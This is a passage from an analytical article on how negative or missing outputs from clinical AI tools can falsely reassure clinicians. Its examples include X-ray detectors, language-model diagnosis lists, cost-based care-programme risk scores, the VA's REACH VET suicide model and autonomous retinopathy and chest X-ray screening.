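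Correct warnings named the drug and explained the danger, and they helped a great deal. The break-even formula used for breast screening implies that software with these gains and losses would reduce omission errors overall if it caught more than about 34% to 47% of prescribing errors, depending on the type of scenario. This calculation does not count the false warnings, which led the students to leave out safe medicines in about 60% to 70% of cases. It also uses results from software that was wrong in half of the scenarios where it was switched on, and Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people find it harder to notice the failures of highly accurate automation.

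The students were also beginners. Only seven of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as fair. Lyell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which general practitioners changed correct prescribing decisions to incorrect ones after seeing wrong advice, though that advice was explicit, like the wrong ratings in the mammography experiments. Experienced prescribers recognise more of the dangerous combinations without help, but they have also had years to get used to the software catching them.

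## Diagnosis: findings and diseases that the system does not name

The software in the earlier sections looks for one kind of problem, and the clinicians using it are mostly looking for the same one. But diagnosis starts with a symptom that many diseases could explain. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, give the example of a 50-year-old man who comes to an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain. His doctor may think first of a heart attack but should also consider a tear in the aorta and a clot in the lungs. This list of possible diseases is called a differential diagnosis. A program that checks for only one of them can correctly rule it out without explaining the man's pain.

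### A correct negative for the wrong disease

Suppose the man has a lung clot. The emergency department takes a chest X-ray, and a program checks it for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which could also cause his pain. It correctly reports that there is none. The program isn't designed to check for clots, and a plain X-ray often looks normal in patients who have them.

The table shows how this result should change the probability the doctor gives each cause. The starting probabilities are invented, and the example assumes that the program's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 and that exactly one of the causes explains the pain.

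| Cause of the pain | Chance before the result | Chance after "no collapsed lung" |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 20% | 3% |
| Lung clot | 20% | 24% |
| Heart attack | 15% | 18% |
| Torn aorta | 5% | 6% |
| Something less dangerous | 40% | 49% |

A collapsed lung is now unlikely, but every other cause, including the clot, has become more likely. Unlike the nodule and the broken rib in the earlier example, these diseases are alternative explanations for the same pain, so evidence against one raises the probability of the others. The chance that the man has one of the four dangerous conditions falls only from 60% to 51%.

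The result can also lose its narrow meaning as staff pass it on. A doctor who reads "no pneumothorax" may tell the next shift that the AI found nothing, and a colleague may take that to mean the X-ray was clear. If that colleague then puts off a CT angiogram that would have shown a blood clot, a correct result has contributed to a missed diagnosis, even though an audit of the program would count the case as a success.

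Tests of such software have to define "normal" narrowly. Toda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, tested a program designed to detect nodules, larger masses and consolidation (cloudy patches in the lung), so they counted X-rays with enlarged hearts or broken ribs as normal if the lungs had none of those three findings. That is a fair way to measure the program's specificity, but an enlarged heart may explain why a patient is breathless.

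### When the software wrongly reports "Normal"

A negative result can also be wrong about the disease it covers. In an experiment published in 2023, six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that they thought came from different AI programs, but the researchers had made them up. Each result, "Normal" or "Abnormal", appeared in the corner of the image, and the experimenter read it aloud. Twelve results were wrong, with four cancers labeled "Normal" and eight healthy patients labeled "Abnormal".

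The researchers also told the radiologists that the AI's results would be kept in two of the sessions and deleted in the other, to imitate the choice of whether to store them in the patient's file. In one of the "kept" sessions, a box outlined the suspicious area on every image labelled "Abnormal". The analysis left out one radiologist, who had doubted the cover story.

| Session | Missed, among the four cancers labelled "Normal" | False alarms, among the eight healthy patients labelled "Abnormal" |
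|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results kept, no boxes | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted, no boxes | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The wrong "Normal" clearly led radiologists to miss more cancers. Working alone, they missed almost none of these four cancers, and the increase in misses was statistically significant in all three AI sessions.

The effect of keeping the results is less certain. Radiologists raised significantly more false alarms when they thought the results would be kept, perhaps because they did not want a record of having contradicted the AI. They also missed more cancers (33.0% against 26.7%), but that difference could be due to chance.

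Outlining the findings with boxes reduced missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, a significant difference, even though none of the four cancers had a box. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved effort, which left the radiologists more attention for the images without them. However, the session with boxes always came last, so the radiologists may have improved with practice. Each percentage is also based on only 20 readings (five radiologists and four cancers), so the apparent benefit amounts to two or three readings.

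The experiment did not test missing outputs. A missing output may be less persuasive than the label "Normal", because a radiologist who sees no output may remember that the software could have failed. It may also be harder to guard against, because it makes no claim about the patient that the radiologist could disagree with. Researchers could compare the two by showing the same cancers to some readers with the label "Normal" and to others with no label, while labelling suspicious images "Abnormal" for everyone.

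Radiologists themselves report little false reassurance. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian surveyed 65 radiologists who used a program that detects bleeding inside the skull (*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*). Only four (6.2%) agreed that they examined a scan less thoroughly when the AI labelled it negative, and only two trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. They may well be right about themselves, because fewer than half believed that the program rarely missed important bleeds. But like the pilots with the false fire message, they may misjudge how much they rely on automation. The question about conflicts also doesn't cover bleeds that both the radiologist and the AI miss, because the two then agree.

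### Lesions that doctors found anyway

A missing output need not mislead a doctor who has already found the lesion. Toda and colleagues had 12 doctors, ranging from junior residents to radiologists, read 200 chest X-rays containing 65 lesions. The doctors marked what they could find, then looked again with the software's marks and revised their answers. The software missed 13 of the lesions, but 12 of those were each found by at least one doctor.

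The result is less comforting for a single patient, because most patients have one or two readers. If each doctor had only a one-in-five chance of finding each lesion, we would still expect the 12 doctors between them to find about 12 of the 13. The researchers had rated ten of the 13 lesions as hard to see, and the doctors working alone found just under half of all lesions with that rating, about the same share as the software.

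Toda and colleagues do not report whether doctors who had found one of these 13 lesions withdrew the finding when no mark appeared. They warn that readers who see the marks from the start may not pay attention to lesions the software missed.

### Diseases missing from a generated list

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can read a description of a patient and list possible diagnoses. The missing output is then a disease left off the list. In an example from *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), a patient had a tear in a heart artery, and the model's list omitted a spasm of the esophagus. This mattered little because the tear was the real problem, but the same omission could be serious for a patient with the same symptoms and a spasm.

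A doctor may assume that a disease missing from a list of ten is unlikely, because the list looks thorough. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested that assumption by giving seven models the hospital records of 158 patients with rare blood diseases and asking for the ten most likely diagnoses. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, included the right disease in 70.3% of cases.

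Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having one of these diseases, and o1-preview leaves it off the list. If the model rarely lists the disease for patients who do not have it, the chance is still about 7%. The chance would be higher for AL amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the organs, because all seven models did poorly on it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well omit fewer diseases.

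Chance also affects which diseases appear. Yu and colleagues gave each model the same record five times and measured how much the lists overlapped. GPT-4o scored 0.152, where 1 means identical lists. If that is an average over pairs of lists, two lists for the same patient shared about three of their ten diseases. A disease missing from the first list might appear if the doctor asked again.

The lists may also be least complete when doctors most need ideas. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a study at Mass General Brigham in which most models became more accurate once they had laboratory results and images. A doctor who asks for a list in order to decide which tests to order does not have those results yet. (The study had switched off the models' web search and reasoning, so it may understate what doctors can now get from them.)

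### What happened when doctors saw incomplete or wrong lists

Yu and colleagues gave 28 doctors five cases each. The doctors made a diagnosis alone, revised it after seeing a list of ten diseases from OpenAI's o1, and revised it again after reading the model's reasoning. The lists significantly improved the less experienced doctors' diagnoses. When the right disease was missing from the list, the odds that a doctor failed to improve were about 46 times as high (95% confidence interval 6 to 5,868).

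That huge ratio is not evidence of harm. Yu and colleagues counted an improvement only if the doctor went on to name the right disease, and a list that omits the disease can hardly help a doctor name it. They also grouped doctors who stayed the same with those who got worse, so a doctor who was wrong both before and after seeing the list counted the same as one who dropped a correct diagnosis, though only the second lost anything by seeing it. The doctors rated these incomplete lists much lower, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings do not show that they had noticed anything missing.

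Another trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% consulted it. One group could see the original advice, while the other could see a version in which the researchers had put errors into the advice for three of the six cases.

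The doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages cover all six cases, including three in which the advice was sound. If the errors did no harm in those three, the reasoning score was about 28 points lower in the other three.

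Even so, the trial shows little about omission. Its registration, as reproduced by Syfrah, describes the errors as "deliberately introduced inaccurate information", which suggests that they included wrong statements, not just missing diseases. The comparison group also received good advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap between the groups may come from losing the help of a correct list. That loss alone would leave doctors no worse off than if they had never used the software.

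*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of wrong suggestions alone. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an LLM's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of the 48 cases (64.6%) where they had been right and the model was wrong. Because the questions were multiple-choice, physicians could still see the right answer when the model suggested a wrong one.

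Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the model's citations supported its wrong answer, but in only eight of 23 when they thought at least one did. When a system leaves a disease off its list, it gives no citations for the omission, so a doctor has no sources to check and find unconvincing.

### Separating an omission from a wrong suggestion

The effect of omission is hard to isolate because a list of suggested diagnoses that lacks the right disease normally contains only wrong ones. The doctor may overlook the right disease because it is missing or because the wrong ones are distracting.

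A trial from before LLMs came into use compared doctors given an incomplete list with doctors given no list. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, randomly assigned 22 doctors to read 16 case histories with or without an AI-generated list of ten diseases. Eight of the lists lacked the right disease. In those cases, doctors with the list included the right disease among their answers 30.7% of the time, compared with 38.6% for doctors without it. The difference was not statistically significant. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 22 percentage points worse with the list to six points better, so the incomplete lists could have done serious harm or none.

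A further analysis of the same trial suggests how the list might cause harm. Doctors could write down up to three diagnoses per case. When the right disease was missing from the system's list, 56% of the diagnoses from doctors who had the list matched an entry on it, about 15 percentage points more than for doctors without it. Both groups wrote almost the same number of diagnoses, so the list's entries seem to have replaced some of the doctors' own ideas. Diagnoses that were not on the list fell by about a quarter, and correct answers fell by about a fifth. The second drop amounts to only seven answers, so the similar size of the two drops may be a coincidence.

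No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of omission. A good one would start by having doctors write down their own diagnoses and the tests they would order, and then randomly assign them to one of four conditions:

| What the doctor sees next | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| The case again, with no list | Shows how often doctors change their minds anyway |
| Nine plausible wrong diseases and the right one | Shows how much a complete list helps |
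| The same nine wrong diseases only | Shows whether an incomplete list is worse than none |
| The same nine, with a persuasive argument for one of them | Shows the extra harm from promoting a wrong disease |

The most important result would be how many doctors named the right disease at the start and then dropped it or cancelled the test for it. In the third condition, the nine wrong diseases could still distract doctors. To test whether doctors treat absence from the list as evidence, researchers could present the same nine names to some doctors as "a few possibilities" and to others as "all the likely diagnoses". If the second group dropped the right disease more often, distraction could not explain the difference, because both groups would have seen the same names.

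### How well history, examination and tests protect the patient

Clinicians have much more information than the software's output. The man with chest pain may have a swollen calf or a low oxygen level, either of which would make a good doctor suspect a clot. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment had no patient histories, so they may have been easier to mislead than they would be at work.

Some evidence from real patients supports this. In *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, an automated system took patients' histories and listed ten possible diseases for each. Half the lists lacked the right disease, and doctors made about half as many errors in those cases as when the list included it, although the difference was not statistically significant. However, the study covers only patients who ended up in hospital, so it leaves out anyone whom a doctor wrongly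 reassured and who never came back. In a separate trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's report from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that doctors did not copy the reports wholesale, but one forgotten disease would barely change such a comparison.

Having the patient's clinical history does not always prevent a misdiagnosis. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment in which 220 physicians saw each patient's history, chest X-ray and the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, they reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time. The article gives no figure for physicians working without AI, so the low accuracy may reflect hard cases rather than the wrong advice. The advice was also, again, explicit.

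The protection is weakest when the output affects which evidence the doctor collects. A CT angiogram would correct the impression left by a clear X-ray, but only if somebody orders one. The output can also affect the history the doctor takes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI's suggestions appeared while doctors were still questioning the patient, and a doctor following up the diseases on the screen may never ask about a swollen calf.

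The doctor and the software may also overlook the same disease. In Yu and colleagues' study, the models tended to do worse on cases that the admitting doctors also found difficult. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates in its title that what a clinician tells a model can influence its recommendations. If a doctor types in three suspected diseases and gets back a list built around them, the list's agreement with the doctor is not an independent check. The first Epic sepsis model had a similar problem, because its score depended partly on whether doctors already suspected an infection.

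A second AI program may not help much in finding what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested LLMs as checkers of clinical notes. The best had an AUC of 0.811 for detecting wrong statements, but a matching test on omissions gave only 0.575, not far above chance. A checker can compare a note with a transcript of the consultation to find omissions, but there is no equivalent record of which diseases should be on a list of possible diagnoses.

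Doctors can guard against omissions from the AI's list by coming up with their own diagnoses before they look at it. In Harada and colleagues' trial, most residents and senior doctors said they did this. Most interns said they checked the list soon after reading the case and only then came up with diagnoses, although they had the least experience to help them notice a missing disease.

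## Care programmes: patients whom a risk score does not select

When a health system uses a risk score to decide who gets extra help, staff may never contact the patients with lower scores, whereas a doctor who overlooks a disease has at least met the patient.

Suppose a health plan has 50,000 patients and enough nurses to support 1,500 of them. Software scores every patient, and an administrator offers places to the top 3%. A nurse calls the patient ranked 1,500th, but the patient ranked 1,501st gets nothing, though their scores may be almost identical.

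"Not selected" means only that 1,500 other patients had higher scores, but people who see the result later may take it to mean more. A cut-off at the top 3% always selects 1,500 patients, even if every patient's risk doubles, so the length of the list reflects the number of places and not the number of people who need one. A manager planning next year's budget may still see 1,500 high-risk patients and conclude that the plan has enough nurses. A doctor may see "High-risk programme: no" in a patient's record and assume that somebody assessed the patient and found no need for help.

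### A score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software of this kind at a large academic hospital. The hospital's care programme gave extra help to patients with complex needs. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital asked their primary care doctor to consider whether they would benefit. Patients below the 55th percentile got neither a place nor a review.

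The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is a convenient substitute for illness because insurers already record it for everyone and sick people usually cost more, but it also depends on how much care people manage to get. Suppose two patients both have diabetes and heart failure. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. Software that predicts cost will rank the second patient lower, even though that patient may need the programme more. If the second patient gets no extra help, their costs may stay low the next year too.

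The software based its risk score on predicted cost. Because of unequal access to care, health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The software predicted cost accurately, so testing its accuracy at predicting cost would not have revealed the problem.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off, which raised the figure to 46.5%. The increase came from swapping patients directly, though it is often taken as the effect of correcting the software. Changing what the software predicted had a smaller effect. When the researchers trained one model to predict cost and another to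 predict the number of active chronic conditions, Black patients made up 14.1% of the first model's top group and 26.7% of the second's. In later work with the manufacturer, a score that combined health and cost removed 84% of the bias the researchers had measured.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The patients' records date from 2013 to 2015, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the results come from one algorithm at one medical center. It is unclear how many health systems have since stopped ranking patients by predicted cost.

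### The top 0.1% at the VA

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a suicide-prevention programme called REACH VET with a much narrower cut-off. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that estimates, each month, the suicide risk of every patient who has had VA care in the past two years. The model uses diagnoses, medication, earlier suicide attempts and other records, and selects the 0.1% of patients at highest estimated risk at each of 141 VA facilities. A coordinator notifies each selected patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient to offer more support, such as a written safety plan for a crisis.

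The VA ranks patients within each facility, so selection depends partly on who else attends the hospital. A patient could be above the cutoff at one hospital and below it at another with the same score.

In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) applied the original model to five months of records from 2018. The table gives monthly averages, and its last two columns are calculated from the first two.

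| | Patients | Suicides within 30 days | Risk | Share of suicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 6,276 | 3.4 | 1 in about 1,850 | 1.9% |
| Everyone else | 6,270,833 | 175.6 | 1 in about 35,700 | 98.1% |

The selected patients had about 19 times the risk of the others, but there were 999 times as many others. If a fraction f of patients has R times the risk of everyone else, the selected group's share of the deaths is

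share = fR / (fR + 1 − f)

If the 0.1% of patients with the highest risk scores are 19.3 times as likely to die as everyone else, they account for 1.9% of deaths. To account for half, they would have to be 999 times as likely to die.

The tier's small size is only part of the reason, and the rest is that suicide is very hard to predict. The tier has 35 times as many places as there were suicides that month, so a perfect model could have included every one.

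Not being selected is therefore almost no evidence that a patient is safe. The monthly risk was 2.85 per 100,000 for all patients and 2.80 for those outside the tier, which is less than 2% lower.

The model did better when Harris and colleagues counted suicide attempts as well as deaths, though 85.5% of these events still occurred among patients outside the top tier. Their figures are not exact for the programme itself, because they appear to have ranked patients nationally instead of by facility, and because the programme was already running in 2018 and may have prevented some suicides among the patients it selected. They believe that any such preventive effect was very small.

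### What a wider cut-off would reach

The VA could select more people. In *Characterizing Veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high-suicide-risk*, Levis, Dimambro and colleagues (2024) looked up the last risk scores of 4,810 VA patients who died by suicide in 2017 or 2018. They also quote an earlier VA estimate for the top 5%. The table combines these with Harris and colleagues' result, using the same total of about 6.28 million patients throughout.

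| Patients selected | Number of patients | Share of suicides among them | Share among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 6,300 | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| Top 1% | 63,000 | 9.4% | 90.6% |
| Top 5% | 314,000 | 24% | 76% |
| Top 24% | 1.5 million | 54% | 46% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the 5% figure covers deaths over a year and the others cover deaths within about a month of the score. But even a programme for 1.5 million people would leave out nearly half of the suicides.

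The patients left out also differed from those selected. Among patients who died, 64% of Black patients and 49% of White patients had scores in the lowest-risk group, which Levis and colleagues defined as everyone outside the top 24%. So did 68% of those aged 75 or over and 38% of those under 35. Patients in the lowest-risk group used fewer mental health services and had more data missing from their records. As with the cost-based score, people who had less contact with the health system could look as if they needed less help. Some of the differences in scores may be accurate, since suicide rates differ between the groups. A study of people who died cannot separate the two explanations.

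The model ranks only patients whom the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has seen in the past two years, so many veterans never get a score. The VA's *VA boosts Veteran suicide risk screening, evaluations to record levels* (2026) reports that more than 60% of veteran suicides are among people who had not been in its care for two years. They have no flag because the model never assessed them, just as a scan that never reached the software has no alert.

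### The current version and the latest evaluation

The VA introduced a new model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. The old model had 61 variables, with weights set in 2017. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide risk* reports that the new one has 650 predictors, draws on the records of more than seven million veterans from 2016 to 2019, identifies cases better and performs equitably across demographic groups. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that, after criticism of how the programme treated women, the VA added military sexual trauma and partner violence to the model and removed race and ethnicity.

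The 98.1% figure comes from the old model, and the new one may well do better. But even if the selected patients' relative risk doubled and the tier stayed at 0.1%, about 96% of suicides would still occur outside the tier.

No evaluation of the new version's effect on patients seems to have appeared yet. In the latest evaluation of the programme, *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk of Suicide*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) studied patients selected between March 2017 and June 2021. They compared the top 0.1% with patients just below the line, in the top 0.3%, and compared that difference with the difference between similar groups before the programme began. They found no significant effect on suicide. The estimate after 24 months was an 8% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. Detecting a 10% difference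 over 12 months would have required about 1.4 million patients.

The programme seems to help in other ways. McCarthy and colleagues had earlier found that selected patients had fewer psychiatric admissions and more new safety plans, and that the probability of a documented suicide attempt fell by 5%. Neither study was designed to measure what happened to unselected patients.

### Do staff treat unselected patients as cleared?

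Under the allocation rules, a patient who scores below the cutoff does not get the programme's call or review. The rules don't show that anyone believes the patient is well, or that the patient gets less of any other care, and there is little direct evidence of either.

The closest thing to direct evidence of administrators' intentions is a line in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on Obermeyer and colleagues' study. It describes the common goal of such software as targeting help to the patients at highest risk "(and screen out low risk)". If that is accurate, health systems use low scores to exclude people as well as high scores to include them. But the line is a summary by researchers, and it does not quote an administrator who decided that unselected patients were healthy or show a budget that counted them as healthy.

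A 2024 review by the VA's inspector general found that more than half of facility staff thought suicide screening was only the job of dedicated prevention teams, according to Power 107's *VA suicide screening doubles after watchdog found mass failures*. Staff who think this could easily assume that someone else has dealt with a patient who is not on the risk model's list. However, the finding concerns screening by questionnaire, and the model may have had nothing to do with it.

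McCarthy and colleagues' tables include the patients just below the risk score cutoff, which allows a rough check. If staff had begun to treat these patients as cleared, their care should have become worse after the programme started.

| Patients in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1% | 2014–2015, before the programme | 2017–2018, during it |
|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide within six months | 0.18% | 0.16% |
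| Got a new safety plan, among those without a recent one | 5.2% | 5.6% |

Neither figure suggests neglect. These patients did have about three fewer mental health visits after they were identified than before, whereas in the earlier period the number had hardly changed. But the trend in visits worsened by nearly as much among the selected patients, so the cause was probably something that affected both groups.

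This is only partly reassuring. The suicide rates are based on roughly 85 deaths in the first period and 60 in the second, and other prevention measures that the VA introduced in those years could have hidden some harm. Patients in the top 0.3% are also likely to be well known to mental health staff already. A missing flag may matter more for a patient in the middle of the ranking whom no clinician is worried about.

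### Why services need a cut-off, and how patients can get around it

A health system with a limited number of nurses has to choose which patients get extra support. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* makes this case for veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals, who have a very high suicide rate. Intensive support is not cost-effective for all of them, but giving it to the 5% with the highest predicted risk would reach between 22% and 32% of those who later die by suicide. The VA's narrower tier also does far better than chance. Among the 6,276 patients it selects, there are 3.4 suicides a month, compared with about one every six months if the VA picked the same number at random each month.

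Abolishing the cut-off would therefore not help the patients below it. These patients are no worse off than they would be without the programme, as long as their other care continues and they can get help in some way that does not depend on the score.

One such way is referral by a clinician who knows the patient. VA clinicians can put their own high-risk flag on a record, whatever the model's ranking. But among the patients in Levis and colleagues' study, clinicians had flagged those in the top 1% nine times as often as the middle group and 58 times as often as the lowest-risk group. They may have been following the model or relying on the same signs, such as an earlier attempt. Either way, they seldom flagged patients whom the model had ranked low. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors' decisions about whom to enroll corrected only a small part of the software's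 bias. Clinician referral works best when doctors can refer anyone, but at that hospital doctors were asked to review only patients above the 55th percentile.

The VA also asks every patient about suicide once a year. By March 2026, 88% of patients had completed the screen within the previous 12 months, and 96% of those found to be at risk had a full evaluation within 24 hours. The screen catches some people with low risk scores, but a negative result can also give false reassurance. McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides were among patients who had screened negative for suicidal thoughts.

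Self-referral is the only one of these routes that also reaches people with no VA record. Any veteran, enrolled in VA care or not, can contact the Veterans Crisis Line by dialling 988 and pressing 1. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA releases annual Veteran suicide prevention report, updated with 2023 data* says all VA health facilities offer same-day emergency mental health care. Self-referral depends on the person being able and willing to ask, and it fails if the staff who answer look up the caller's risk tier and treat a low one as a reason for doubt.

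Harris and colleagues call unselected patients "lower risk" instead of "low risk" because some of them are in great danger. A record entry such as "not in this month's top 0.1%" would be even clearer, since it gives the date and the selection rule without describing the patient's health.

Finally, someone has to check what happens to patients who score below the cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they compared the scores with a separate measure of illness. For suicide, a sample of 5,000 unselected patients would be too small to be useful, since it would include a death only about once every seven months. The VA therefore has to count the deaths among all its patients, and a smaller health system may have too few deaths to learn much from them.

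## Systems that are tested to say “negative”

A veteran outside the VA's top risk tier gets no result, so anyone reading the record has to guess what the missing result means. Some systems explicitly report a negative instead, but that can also mislead. In the experiment with invented chest X-ray results, a false "Normal" led radiologists to miss cancers that they nearly always found on their own. A negative deserves trust only if it is a tested negative, meaning that somebody has measured its error rate for the way clinicians use it.

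### Three possible results from a photograph of the eye

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness and often has no early symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular checks. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks for it without an eye specialist. According to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*, a trained operator takes two photographs of each eye and the software returns a result in less than a minute. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the result comes with an instruction to refer the patient to an eye care professional. If it does not, the result is "not detected", with an instruction to retest in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyze, the software reports insufficient image quality instead of either result, so the operator can take new ones or refer the patient.

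This negative result has a much narrower meaning than an unmarked image. It covers only one disease above one level of severity, so a patient with glaucoma or mild retinopathy can correctly receive it. It is also valid only for a limited time.

FDA authorized the software in April 2018, after a trial at ten primary care sites with 900 patients who had no known history of retinopathy. Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 89.5%, so a negative result cut the odds of disease to about a seventh. If 10% of patients have more than mild retinopathy, about 1.5% of those who test negative still have it.

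The software could not grade the photographs of about 4% of the patients in that trial. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and the software rejects the photographs of 40, including eight who have the disease. The eight is an invented figure, set high because cataracts and bleeding inside the eye can spoil a photograph. Of the other 92 people with the disease, the software misses about 12. If it reported the 40 failures as negative, the clinic would wrongly reassure about 20 people instead of 12, and the residual risk would rise from 1.5% to 2.4%. A separate quality result shows that those 40 people still need to be assessed, but somebody has to act on it.

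In a more recent study of routine screening in England, commercial systems had high sensitivity for medium-risk and high-risk retinopathy, with similar results across age, sex and ethnic groups. Sensitivity for milder retinopathy with signs of damage near the center of the retina varied more, from 79.5% to 98.3% depending on the vendor. The systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy. The risk of missed disease after a "negative" result could therefore be quite different at two clinics. A retest after a year gives the clinic another chance to find slow-moving disease, but only if the patient comes back.

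Such systems are also moving into new settings. In *Real-world integration of an autonomous artificial intelligence system for diabetic retinopathy screening*, Gil, Arad and colleagues (2026) evaluated one in a hospital endocrinology clinic, where they invited adults with diabetes and no previously reported retinopathy. England has been more cautious, and its national programme has relied on up to three trained human graders, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*.

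### One chest X-ray in five

A negative result on a chest X-ray is harder to test, because "normal" means ruling out dozens of findings instead of one disease. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month silent trial of Annalise CXR Enterprise at five NHS hospital sites. The software analyzed 63,083 adult X-rays without influencing how the hospitals handled them.

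The threshold was cautious, and the software classified 80% of the X-rays as abnormal, although radiologists had reported only about 47% as abnormal. It classified the other 12,422 as normal. Sensitivity was 97%. Specificity was 35%, meaning that the software recognised only about a third of the normal X-rays.

The reports disagreed with about 750 of the 12,422 normal results, which gives a negative predictive value of 94%. The researchers had used a language program to sort the reports into normal and abnormal, and they excluded 412 of these disagreements because the program had labelled the reports wrongly. Experts reviewed the remaining disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses, most of them subtle or overlapping lesions.

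Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 misses divided by all 63,083 X-rays. But the software called four-fifths of those X-rays abnormal, so they could not have falsely reassured anybody. A doctor with a normal result needs the rate among the X-rays the software called normal, which was 0.25%, or one in 400. Neither figure measures the share of serious abnormalities that the software missed, because that would require knowing how many of the 63,083 patients had one.

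The true rate could be higher, because the trial, like Kunst and colleagues' stroke study, would usually not detect an abnormality that both the software and the radiologist had missed. Radiologists do miss abnormalities, and Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* describes a study led by Louis Plesner in which software made fewer critical misses than physicians in many cases.

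The NHS performs more than seven million chest X-rays a year. If it used this software on all of them with the same results, and nobody read the ones it called normal, radiologists would have about 1.4 million fewer X-rays to read, but they would no longer catch about 3,400 clinically significant abnormalities. Storey and colleagues instead propose reading the apparently normal X-rays later than the rest. A miss by the software would then cause a delay, as in lung-clot triage.

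### Where software may report without a radiologist

In the European Union, at least two products are authorized to issue normal reports on their own. Both have the CE mark that medical devices need for sale there, and both are in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class. One of them, ChestLink from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has been certified for autonomous chest X-ray analysis since 2022, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. It removes X-rays from the radiologists' worklist when it classifies them as normal with high confidence.

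The other is for breast screening. The Berlin company Vara announced its certification in September (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). The software may report mammograms that it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads every other mammogram. The certification covers organised screening programmes and excludes women with symptoms. Constantin points out that Vara's main study, which covered 461,818 women, tested a different way of using the software. It is therefore only indirect evidence about what happens when nobody reads the normal mammograms. A CE mark also doesn't oblige anyone to use the product. Vara itself doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt this mode "tomorrow", and national guidelines may not yet allow it.

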